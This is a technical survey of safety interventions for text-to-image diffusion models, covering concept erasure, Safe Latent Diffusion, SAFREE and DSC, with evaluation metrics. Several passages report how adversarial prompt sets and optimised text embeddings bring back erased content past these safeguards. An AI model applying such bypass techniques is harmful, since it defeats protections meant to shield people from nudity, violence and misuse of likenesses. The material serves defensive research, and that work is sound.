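# Plug-and-play safety interventions for pretrained generative models

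## What plug-and-play means for a trained generator

A plug-and-play safety intervention stops a trained generative model from producing a chosen kind of content without retraining it from scratch. The model is usually a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture. The content to block may be nudity, a living artist's style, the likeness of a real person or a kind of object. Image generators can produce all of these because developers train them on pictures scraped from the web. A developer could clean the data and start over, but Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put the compute for one such run at roughly 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion v2, an open and much-studied generator. Requests to block content also keep arriving after the model is in use.

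The base model is the trained generator to which someone applies an intervention. Unlearning means changing a trained model, or the way people use it, so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data, knowledge or abilities. Unlearning a concept, such as nudity or a painter's style, is called concept erasure. Authors disagree about how much the term "plug-and-play" implies.

### From a prompt to a picture

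Stable Diffusion has three main parts that turn a prompt such as "a horse in a snowy field" into an image: a text encoder, a denoising network and an image decoder. It follows the latent diffusion design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Together these vectors form the text embedding, written $c$ below. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

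The picture itself begins as random noise. The noise fills a small grid of numbers, the latent, which is a compressed stand-in for the pixels and much cheaper to work on. During training, the developers add a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a real image and adjust the denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ until it estimates that noise well:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

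Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. To generate a picture, the program reverses the noising process. The network estimates the noise in the current latent, the program subtracts some of it, and the slightly cleaner latent goes back into the network. After perhaps fifty rounds, the result is a picture of a horse in a field.

The prompt enters each round through cross-attention layers. For every location in the latent, such a layer computes a query $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$ from the network's internal image features $\varphi(z_t)$. For every token it computes a key $K = W_K\,c$ and a value $V = W_V\,c$. The output is

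$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In words, each location receives a mixture of the tokens' values, and the tokens whose keys best match its query get the most weight. Where the animal is taking shape, "horse" tends to weigh heavily; further up, "snowy" and "field" do. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are therefore the passage from text to image, and several methods edit exactly these two.

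Left to itself, the network follows the prompt rather weakly. Classifier-free guidance strengthens its effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained one network to work both with a condition and without one, by replacing the condition with an empty token in a random share of the training examples. At each sampling step the program then computes both estimates and combines them:

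$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

Work on Stable Diffusion usually has the same rule in another form, for instance in *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022):

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

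The two agree when $s = 1 + w$. The difference in the brackets is the prompt's contribution, the push towards a horse and snow. With $s = 1$ the program uses the ordinary estimate with the prompt. A larger $s$ exaggerates the push, which improves individual pictures but reduces the variety between them. Because the noise estimate is a sum of terms, a safety method can add another term that points away from unwanted content.

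Once the last round is over, the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

Every stage offers a place to intervene. Two surveys sort the methods partly by that place: Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*. In the order in which the horse prompt passes them, the places are these:

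| Place | What an intervention does there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Blocks it or rewrites it | ORES |
| Text encoder | Changes the encoder's weights | Safe-CLIP |
| Text embedding | Corrects the vectors before the denoiser receives them | SAFREE |
| Cross-attention | Computes new values for $W_K$ and $W_V$ | UCE |
| Inside the denoiser | Adds a small module or switches off internal features | SAeUron |
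| Guidance | Adds a term to the noise estimate | Safe Latent Diffusion |
| Finished picture | Withholds it from the user | Any output filter |

Prompt filters and output filters, at the two ends of the table, are the easiest interventions to build and the easiest to get around. A prompt filter that blocks the word "horse" lets through "a jockey at the racetrack", a prompt that Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) use in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* to show how context alone can lead a model to generate a horse. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) describes prompt filters as brittle against rewording and deliberate attack, and Xie and colleagues note that users can also circumvent output filters. These weaknesses explain the interest in the interventions between the two ends, which act on the image while the model generates it.

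### Two aims, and an older standard

Suppose an operator wants no more horses. Write $G$ for the base generator, $G'$ for the generator with the intervention in place, and $c^*$ for the target concept. The operator has two aims:

- on every target prompt $q$, the picture $G'(q)$ contains no $c^*$;
- on every other prompt, $G'(q) = G(q)$, given the same starting noise.

Nobody can check this for all prompts, so researchers use weaker versions. Lee and colleagues use a recognition model $F$ that labels the concept in a picture. They require $F(G'(q)) \neq c^*$ whenever the prompt contains the target, and $F(G'(q)) = c$ whenever it contains some other concept $c$. A donkey may look quite different from before, as long as $F$ still labels it a donkey. The requirement does not cover the jockey prompt, since it does not contain the word "horse".

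Wang and colleagues close that gap. Their generator achieves $\varepsilon$-robust unlearning if, for all prompts $p$ whatsoever,

$$\Pr\left[\,c^* \text{ appears in the picture generated from } p\,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

This definition counts leakage, the return of an erased concept under prompts that do not name it, as failure. Preservation depends on the activations at one cross-attention layer, meaning the numbers that the layer outputs. On prompts for non-target concepts, the intervention must shift these activations by less than a bound $\gamma$ on average. Even with a small $\gamma$, the intervention can ruin one concept, such as donkeys, if it hardly shifts the activations for most others.

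The jockey prompt also reveals a problem with the aims themselves. The intervention must remove the horse if this is a target prompt, but leave the output unchanged, horse included, if it is one of the "others". The operator must decide which prompts belong to the target before anyone can say whether an intervention has worked, and that decision is partly arbitrary for a concept like a horse, which naturally appears alongside many others.

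Unlearning was originally judged by a different standard, based on training data. The right to erasure in European Union data protection law first motivated it, because a person may ask a company to delete their records after the company has trained a model on them. Let $D$ be the training set and $S$ the examples to forget. The "gold standard" is a model trained from scratch on $D$ without $S$, and a method that uses less compute succeeds to the extent that its result matches that model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain why this standard works poorly for concepts. A developer can delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrain, and the new model may still produce a recognisable Spiderman because it generalises from what remains, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything that contributes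 (comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue) would remove far more than anyone asked for.

A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. A retrained model meets the data standard by construction but may fail the output standard. A generator that never produces a horse meets the output standard, even though every horse photograph in the training set still affects its weights.

### Suppression and removal

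Removal takes the ability to produce some content out of the model, while suppression keeps the content out of the outputs and may leave the ability intact. Bogen and colleagues define removal more strictly, as eliminating the effect of particular training data on the weights. In practice this requires retraining or a procedure with a proven relation to retraining. They count everything else as suppression, including further training that pushes a model away from a concept, edits to its weights, and filters on its inputs or outputs. By that definition, most of what researchers publish as unlearning for generative models is suppression.

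Editing a model's weights can arguably remove an ability. If an edited model produced no horse under any input, one could reasonably say that it had lost the ability to do so, even if the horse photographs it was trained on still influenced other parts of its weights. Prompting the model can show that the ability remains, but it can't prove that the ability is gone.

A detachable module leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged, so anyone who removes it has the original generator back, with every ability it had. How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that generates pictures on its own servers decides whether the module stays on, but a developer who publishes the weights lets every user decide. A filter also has to contain information about Spiderman to recognise him, so the system as a whole retains the concept even if the generator inside it does not.

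*SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, still presents suppression as the more practical choice, because true removal often means modifying all of a model's parameters and is hard to guarantee even then. Suppression can act on a language model's input, hidden states or output scores, much like the options for images in the table above. It can also handle diffuse concepts that don't correspond to a definite set of training examples. But Bogen and colleagues expect suppression to fall short where a law requires a company to delete specific data from a model.

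### Three meanings of "no retraining"

The claim that a method works "without retraining" has at least three meanings in this literature.

In its weakest sense, "plug-and-play" means that nobody trains the model from scratch. Xie and colleagues say concept erasure works without retraining, but their survey includes methods such as AdvUnlearn that continue to train part of the generator. These methods only avoid repeating the original training run.

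In a stronger sense, plug-and-play means that the base model needs no further training, though a component added to it may. Nguyen and Patel (2025) use the term this way in *CGCE*. They leave the generator's weights unchanged and train a small classifier on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. The classifier then detects and corrects unsafe text embeddings.

The strongest is that nobody trains anything, and for this the usual word is "training-free". It invites a misunderstanding. A closed-form edit computes new cross-attention weights by solving an equation, with no training at all, and *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* accordingly groups such edits with training-free interventions. The base weights have changed all the same. Whether a method needs training and whether it alters the base model are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

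| | Needs training | Needs no training |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights change | Fine-tuning | Closed-form editing |
| Base weights stay fixed | Trained classifiers and adapters | Steering of guidance, projection of embeddings |

The usual classification, which Kim and Qi use, has three families: fine-tuning, which adjusts weights in repeated small steps; closed-form editing, which computes the new weights directly; and inference-time intervention, which leaves the weights alone and acts while the model generates. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) still use it to sort the twelve methods in *eval-unlearn*, a software library for comparing methods. Adapters, small trained modules added to a network whose own weights stay fixed, could reasonably go under either fine-tuning or inference-time intervention. Kim and Qi discuss the adapter method SPM under fine-tuning, presumably because the adapter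 has to be trained, whereas Wang and colleagues place it among the inference-time methods, since the base weights do not change.

The term "plug-and-play" is used just as loosely. Kim and Qi apply it to a fine-tuned CLIP text encoder because the new encoder can replace the old one in any generator that relies on CLIP. They use the term to mean reuse across models. Nguyen and Patel require reuse too, but they also require the generator to keep its original weights, and replacing the text encoder changes those weights.

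### Four tests

Since the labels settle so little, it is better to put four questions to each method.

1. Are the base weights unchanged? If they are, the operator can recover the original model exactly. Some interventions also include a gate, a detector that lets them act only when the input or the generation looks unsafe. Whenever the gate stays shut, the output is identical to that of the base model, which is the aim of preservation in its full form.

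2. What does someone have to train? The answer may be nothing, a classifier, an adapter or the generator itself. It also matters whether the training covers many concepts at once or has to start again for each.

3. Does the method move to other models as it is? This depends on the part of the generator that it relies on. Kim and Qi describe inference-time methods as model-agnostic, but Nguyen and Patel point to a large exception. FLUX, a more recent image generator, does without standard classifier-free guidance, so a method that works by altering the guidance has nothing there to alter. The same holds for generators that do not use diffusion at all. Methods that act on text embeddings depend in turn on the text encoder, and a matrix that someone computed for one network will not in general fit another.

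4. Can the operator detach it, and combine it with others? Requests come one at a time, and an operator may want to withdraw one later. Changes to the weights pile up. When Lee and colleagues erased twelve concepts one after another by fine-tuning, the model ended up unable to generate meaningful pictures, even for concepts that nobody had asked it to lose. Separate modules avoid that cumulative drift, though several of them acting on one picture may still interfere with each other.

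A method can be plug-and-play in one respect but not in another. For example, closed-form editing needs no training but changes the base weights, while a trained adapter leaves those weights unchanged but may work only with the model it was trained for.

### How researchers score an intervention

The forgetting rate measures erasure. Researchers generate many pictures from target prompts and report the share in which a classifier does not find the target, so higher is better. Lee and colleagues call essentially the same quantity unlearning accuracy. Despite its name, the "erasure success rate" in Kim and Qi is, by its formula, the share of pictures in which the classifier still finds the concept, so a lower value means better erasure. Papers on deliberate attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that bring the concept back, and again lower is better.

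For general picture quality the standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It compares two sets of pictures, such as a generator's output and a collection of real photographs. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of features, and the researchers compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in each set. The distance is then

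$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

and a low value means that the two sets resemble each other statistically. FID does not register whether a picture fits its prompt. The CLIP score does: it is the cosine similarity, usually rescaled, between CLIP's vector for the picture and CLIP's vector for the prompt. Higher is better on prompts that the intervention ought to leave alone. On target prompts a drop is what the operator wants.

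Researchers commonly compute both on captions from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs. They are therefore better at detecting a general decline than one limited to a few concepts. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) cites a case in which erasing "garbage truck" also degraded "tow truck". Few COCO captions mention tow trucks, so the loss would barely change an average over thousands of captions.

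Accuracy on retained concepts measures such collateral damage. It is the share of images, generated from prompts for concepts the model should keep, in which a classifier finds the right concept. How informative this number is depends on which concepts are tested. Lee and colleagues report it separately for in-domain concepts, which resemble the target, and cross-domain concepts, which do not. If the target is one painter's style, other styles are in-domain and cats are cross-domain. In their experiments, in-domain accuracy was much harder to preserve, and accuracy was lower for retained concepts closer to the target in the text embedding.

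Comparing such figures across papers is risky because the tests use different prompts, classifiers and settings. Mansi and colleagues built their library for this reason, and it runs eleven of its twelve methods on the same base model, Stable Diffusion v1.4.

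## Steering image generation with Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE

Classifier-free guidance amplifies the difference that a prompt makes to the noise estimate. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) also subtracts part of the difference made by a second text, in which the operator describes unsafe content. The network estimates the noise for this text as well. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for Stable Diffusion. It needs no further training because the network has already learned what violence or nudity looks like from its training pictures.

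### A third noise estimate

At every step the network now makes three estimates from the same latent: $\epsilon_\varnothing$ without a prompt, $\epsilon_p$ with the user's prompt and $\epsilon_S$ with the safety text. The program combines them as

$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,\bigl(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing - \gamma\bigr), \qquad \gamma = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

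Without $\gamma$ this is ordinary guidance at scale $s$. The weight $\mu$ takes a separate value for every number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\bigl(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S|\bigr) & \text{if } \epsilon_p - \epsilon_S < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_S$ is the safety scale and $\lambda$ is the threshold. The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", but "max" cannot be what Schramowski and colleagues meant. They write that they clip the factor, and that a larger $s_S$ only sets more of the values to 1. With "max", the weight could never fall below 1, and it could reach the hundreds at the scales they recommend.

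Take a single number in the latent. Suppose the estimates are 0.10 without a prompt, 0.50 with it and 0.70 with the safety text, and the guidance scale is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives

$$0.10 + 7.5\,(0.50 - 0.10) = 3.10$$

Now fix $\mu$ at 0.5 for illustration. The safety term is $0.5 \times (0.70 - 0.10) = 0.30$, and the result falls to

$$0.10 + 7.5\,(0.40 - 0.30) = 0.85$$

In practice $\mu$ would rarely be 0.5. The estimates with the prompt and with the safety text differ by 0.20 here, so a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a safety scale of 2.5. Schramowski and colleagues recommend scales of 100 to 3,000, at which the weight reaches its ceiling of 1 and the result is −1.40. At a scale of 1,000, only differences smaller than 0.001 give a weight between 0 and 1, so in effect $\mu$ is 1 for some parts of the latent and 0 for others.

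SLD corrects a number only if the difference is below the threshold. If the safety text had given 0.30 instead of 0.70, the difference would be +0.20, far above the recommended thresholds of 0 to 0.03, and SLD would leave the number unchanged. Because the comparison takes the sign into account, SLD can treat mirror-image cases differently. If all three original estimates were negative (−0.10, −0.50 and −0.70), the difference would again be +0.20 and SLD would make no correction.

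Two further parameters control the timing. During the first $\delta$ steps, the warm-up, the program subtracts nothing, so that the composition of the picture can form undisturbed. Momentum then strengthens a push that keeps going in the same direction. The program keeps a running average $\nu$ of past safety terms, starting at zero, and adds a share $s_m$ of it:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s_m\,\nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m\,\nu_t + (1-\beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

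If the first part of $\gamma_t$ stays constant at 0.30 and $s_m$ is 0.5, the whole term climbs towards $0.30/(1-0.5) = 0.60$, twice its original size. The average starts building up during the warm-up, so content that takes shape in those steps is strongly corrected afterwards.

Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up $\delta$ | Scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
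|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Safe Latent Diffusion's weak setting removes superficial blood splatters but may leave nudity in an oil painting. The medium setting tends to put a naked figure in a bikini, and the two stronger settings tend to put it in something closer to a dress. The *Diffusers documentation*, for Hugging Face's open library of diffusion models, lists defaults that match the medium setting, with a scale of 1,000, ten warm-up steps and a threshold of 0.01.

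The safety text is a list of twenty terms, including "hate", "nudity", "drug use" and "weapons", and an operator can edit it freely. All twenty terms produce one joint estimate, and so a single direction, which may not suit them all. *When Safety Collides* (2026) computed a separate direction for each category of harm and found that the directions consistently diverged across prompts and throughout the denoising steps, which makes a single direction a compromise between them.

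### The I2P prompts

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a set of 4,703 prompts that later work still uses. They searched Lexica, a site that stores Stable Diffusion images with their prompts, for 26 keywords and took up to 250 prompts for each. The prompts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Because Lexica matches searches to the images rather than to the wording of the prompts, many of the prompts sound harmless. An automatic toxicity scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them.

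For each prompt, they generated ten pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it: Q16, which covers many kinds of offensive content, or NudeNet, which detects nudity. Without protection, 39% of pictures were flagged. The four settings reduced this to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9%. Q16 wrongly flags roughly 9% of pictures, so many of the pictures still flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless.

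Negative prompting, a simpler method, replaces the empty prompt in ordinary guidance with the safety text. On the same test, it reduced the share to 18%, about the same as SLD's medium setting. SLD's main advantage is that an operator can choose how strongly and how early to intervene, whereas a negative prompt usually changes the whole picture.

The team also ran SLD on Stable Diffusion v2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training data. On the sexual prompts, v2.0 still produced inappropriate images 29% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered v1.4. SLD's strongest setting lowered these rates to 5% for v2.0 and 6% for v1.4, so steering v1.4 reduced inappropriate images far more than filtering the training data had.

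SLD reduced a bias that Stable Diffusion v1.4 had learned from its training data, but did not eliminate it. When prompted with a country's name followed by "body", the model produced nudity in 35% of images on average across fifty countries, and in over 75% for Japan. SLD's strong setting lowered the average to 9.25% and Japan's share to 12%, but countries with higher shares before still tended to have higher shares afterwards.

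SLD seems to reduce picture quality only modestly. FID on COCO captions rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting. In a user study, about 63% of judgements rated the SLD picture as equal to or better than the original, though this includes every tie.

These results date from 2022 and concern prompts that ordinary users wrote. Nobody had designed them to defeat SLD.

### SAFREE: finding and projecting unsafe tokens

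Attackers do design such prompts, often by using a program to search for strings that bring back the blocked content. In *SAFREE*, Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested four collections of these prompts on SLD at its strongest setting, with nudity as the target. Between 48% and 84% of the attacks succeeded. Many of the prompts are gibberish to a human, but the text encoder still maps them into the same vector space as ordinary prompts. SAFREE therefore looks for unsafe meaning in the text embedding before it reaches the denoiser.

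The operator first lists phrases for the concept to block, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography". The text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix $C$. All weighted sums of the columns form the unsafe subspace. The projection onto it is

$$P_C = C\,(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

so for any vector $v$, $(I - P_C)\,v$ is the part of $v$ that the unsafe phrases do not account for, and its length is the distance from $v$ to the subspace.

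SAFREE then checks which tokens pull the prompt towards that subspace. For each token $i$, it averages the vectors of the other tokens to get $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$ and measures this average's distance from the subspace, $d_i = \lVert (I - P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \rVert$. A large $d_i$ means that removing token $i$ moves the prompt further from the unsafe subspace. SAFREE flags a token if $d_i$ exceeds the mean of the other distances by more than 1%.

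Suppose that vectors have two components and that the unsafe subspace is the horizontal axis, so that a vector's distance from the subspace is its second component. A prompt has three tokens, (0.2, 1.0), (0.1, 1.0) and (1.0, 0.1). Leaving out the third gives an average of (0.15, 1.0), at distance 1.0. Leaving out either of the others gives a distance of 0.55, so SAFREE flags only the third token.

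SAFREE compares each token only with the rest of the same prompt and doesn't check whether the prompt as a whole is near the subspace. Even a harmless prompt like "a horse in a snowy field" has a token that is closest to the unsafe phrases, and SAFREE will alter that token if it stands out by more than 1%.

Deleting a flagged token would leave a gap that the generator handles badly. SAFREE replaces its vector $p_i$ with

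$$P_I\,(I - P_C)\,p_i$$

and keeps all the other tokens as they were. The inner factor strips out the unsafe part. In the example it turns (1.0, 0.1) into (0, 0.1). The outer factor $P_I$ projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages $\bar{p}_{\setminus i}$, so that the new vector stays close to what the prompt could have expressed. The second projection can bring back a little of the unsafe part, since two projections applied in succession do not in general preserve the effect of the first.

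The next stage decides for how many denoising steps the program uses the altered embedding. The limit is

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\bigl(1 - \cos(p,\, p_{proj})\bigr)$$

rounded to a whole number, where $p_{proj}$ is the prompt's embedding after projection. After that the original embedding takes over again. The more the projection changes the embedding, the longer the altered version stays in use. The range is narrower than the word "adaptive" suggests, however. The sigmoid gives 0.5 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0.88 when they point in opposite directions, so the limit always lies between 5 and 9.

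Finally, SAFREE adjusts the latent features inside the denoiser. It computes them once with the original embedding and once with the altered one, then splits both into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Low frequencies carry the layout, colours and style of a picture. Where the altered embedding has made a low frequency stronger, SAFREE multiplies it by a factor below 1. This follows the published formula and fits the stated purpose of reducing features that the altered embedding accentuates, although one sentence in the paper reverses the comparison.

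### How well SAFREE works, and on which generators

Yoon and colleagues measured the attack success rate for nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4. MACE, included here for comparison, changes the model's weights by training.

| Prompts | No protection | SLD, Max | SAFREE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 11.5% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 74.2% | 38.4% | 14.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 57.0% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
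| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 83.7% | 58.5% | 18.3% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 47.9% | 28.2% | 17.6% |

SAFREE does much better than SLD throughout, but it still lets through more than half of the MMA-Diffusion attacks, and MACE is safer in every row. The tradeoff is that MACE's images match their prompts less closely, with a CLIP score of 29.4 on COCO captions, against 31.1 for SAFREE and 31.3 for the unprotected model. Yoon and colleagues claim that SAFREE has lower attack rates than all other training-free methods on every set, but RECE, a closed-form edit, had a slightly lower rate on P4D, at 38.1%.

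Most of SAFREE's protection comes from finding the right tokens. When the team replaced the flagged tokens with an empty embedding and left out the later stages, attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time on P4D and 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion. The complete method has a lower attack success rate on P4D but a higher one on MMA-Diffusion. The projection mainly improves picture quality, because an empty embedding in the middle of a prompt disrupts the rest of the prompt.

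When SAFREE removes an artistic style, it does some damage to related content. With "Van Gogh" as the target, the language model GPT-4o recognised his style in 35% of the pictures requested in that style, down from 95%. Its accuracy for the other artists in the test also fell, from 95% to 85%. Pictures in those artists' styles differed more from the originals with SAFREE (0.31 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference) than with SLD (0.10) or the weight-editing method UCE (0.05).

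Yoon and colleagues then applied SAFREE to four other generators without any training. Two of them generate images: SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion v1.4, and Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a different kind of denoiser, a transformer. On MMA-Diffusion, the attack success rate fell from 50.1% to 16.9% on SDXL and from 52.8% to 16.5% on Stable Diffusion 3. Ring-A-Bell attacks were harder to block on Stable Diffusion 3, where the success rate fell from 64.6% to 43.0%.

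The other two, ZeroScopeT2V and CogVideoX-5B, generate video from text. GPT-4o judged sixteen frames from each clip, using 296 prompts in five categories. SAFREE reduced the share of unsafe output for sexual content from 51.5% to 18.2% on ZeroScopeT2V and from 75.8% to 30.3% on CogVideoX-5B. For violence, the share fell only from 71.7% to 50.6% and from 80.1% to 59.0%. SAFREE thus runs on quite different generators, but its effect depends heavily on the kind of content.

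### Guidance on a model that has already unlearned

Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) tested adding SLD or SAFREE to generators already fine-tuned to unlearn a concept. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, they report that the combination often adds little protection and sometimes makes things worse.

The earlier example shows why. SLD needs a network that reacts to the safety text. Suppose unlearning has taught the network to almost ignore "nudity", so that the estimate with the safety text is 0.12 instead of 0.70. The estimate with the user's prompt is still 0.50, perhaps because the prompt's unusual wording still leads to the unsafe content. The difference is now +0.38, so SLD's weight is zero and the result stays at 3.10. Schramowski and colleagues noted this dependence and therefore advised against removing all inappropriate material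 from training data. SAFREE has a related problem because it removes the meaning of the listed words from the prompt, and the unlearned network presumably already ignores those words.

Shin and colleagues worked with DUO, a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. They made four versions with different values of a parameter $\beta$, where a lower value allows stronger unlearning. For nudity they used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts and counted the share of outputs in which NudeNet found none:

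| $\beta$ | DUO alone | With SLD | With SAFREE | SLD, learned embedding | SAFREE, learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 93.7% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 84.2% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| 2,000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 93.7% | 94.7% |

The last two columns show their repair. Instead of describing the unsafe content in words, they search for a vector to which the unlearned network still responds. They take harmful pictures, keep the network's weights fixed and adjust only the text embedding $c$ until the network estimates the noise in those pictures well:

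$$c_* = \arg\min_{c}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the original training objective, except that it optimizes the prompt instead of the weights. The resulting vector $c_*$ then replaces the list of words in SLD or SAFREE. The existence of this vector is evidence that DUO suppressed the concept without removing it. Attackers use the same procedure to bring back erased content.

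The paper's title somewhat overstates its results. On 150 violent prompts from I2P, ordinary SLD raised the share of safe outputs from 18.7% to 58.0% for the most weakly unlearned version and from 61.3% to 76.0% for the next, but lowered it from 60.7% to 56.0% for the most strongly unlearned version. Guidance by words evidently still works where unlearning has left the network's response to those words largely intact.

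The learned embedding also changes the images more than ordinary SLD does. Shin and colleagues measured similarity to the original Stable Diffusion's output on a scale where 1 means identical. For nudity at $\beta = 1{,}000$, similarity fell from 0.74 with ordinary SLD to 0.63 with the learned embedding. The most weakly unlearned version, combined with SLD and the learned embedding, reached 93.7% safety at a similarity of 0.71. DUO alone at $\beta = 500$ reached 92.6% safety at 0.70, so stronger unlearning without SLD gave nearly the same result for nudity. For violence, the combination was clearly better.

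Finding the vector takes about fifteen minutes for each unlearned model and requires a set of harmful images, 77 for nudity. One vector may work for several models, though. The one found for $\beta = 500$ gave a share of safe images above 90% on each of the other three versions, all derived from the same base model. Not every add-on shares the weakness, since SafeRedir, a trained module that redirects prompt embeddings, has improved results on unlearned models.

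### Separating the safety decisions

SLD and SAFREE both use a single list of unsafe terms to define what to avoid, detect it, determine the correction and influence how long the correction lasts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) attributes many remaining failures to using one list for all four purposes. When harmful and harmless content are entangled in a partly generated image, a correction built only from the unsafe terms may be too weak or may damage what the user legitimately asked for.

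The proposed algorithm, DSC, runs on top of an existing safeguard and adds its own correction in five stages at each denoising step.

1. It collects evidence from noise estimates that the safeguard computes anyway. With SLD, the unsafe evidence is $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_S$ and the evidence for the user's intention is $\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing$.

2. It scores each candidate correction on how well it matches the unsafe evidence, how compatible it is with the user's intention, how far the two overlap and how much of the picture it covers.

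3. It discards candidates that fail fixed limits on the last three scores and picks the one that best matches the unsafe evidence. If none is left, DSC adds nothing and the safeguard's ordinary step stands.

4. It builds the correction. A "suppressive" one applies the unsafe direction $v$ directly. A "balanced" one first subtracts part of what $v$ shares with the direction $h$ that preserves the prompt, $\frac{\langle v, h\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h$, and subtracts more of it when the overlap is larger.

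5. It sets the strength, and begins to withdraw the correction after 72% of the steps.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, adding DSC to SLD cut the attack success rate on 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts from 88.1% to 16.9%, and adding it to SAFREE cut the rate from 60.1% to 16.7%. Safety-Guided Flow, another add-on, reached 29.7% and 42.3%, respectively. All five stages of DSC seem to matter, since replacing any one with SAFREE's default behaviour raised the rate to between 39% and 49%. DSC adds only 0.16 seconds per image to SAFREE's 4.94.

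Human ratings support the comparison with Safety-Guided Flow. Five doctoral students, who did not know which method had produced each picture, rated 13.1% of the pictures from SAFREE with DSC as unsafe, against 47.9% for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow. On a broader set of prompts in seven categories, the improvement over plain SAFREE was smaller in the human ratings than in an automatic classifier's. The unsafe share fell from 13.0% to 10.7% according to the human raters, and from 15.3% to 8.8% according to the classifier.

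Prompt agreement fell slightly. With SAFREE, the CLIP score dropped from 30.98 to 30.36, although FID improved. The attack prompts all came from existing collections, so DSC was not tested against someone searching for prompts that defeat it specifically. The paper came without code, which makes the results harder to check independently.

### Both methods under the four tests

SLD and SAFREE leave the base weights unchanged, but while they are on, either may change the image a harmless prompt produces. SLD doesn't check the prompt as a whole before deciding whether to act, and it can correct any part of any latent. SAFREE leaves a prompt unchanged if it flags no tokens, but because it uses a relative comparison, it may flag tokens even in harmless prompts.

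Neither method requires training in its original form. The operator supplies a list of words and can extend it at any time. Both methods slow down generation. On the same graphics card, Yoon and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds per image for each method, compared with 6.8 for a generator whose weights UCE had edited. SLD is slower because the network makes three estimates per step, while ordinary guidance needs two. Using a learned embedding with either method does require training, but only of a single vector.

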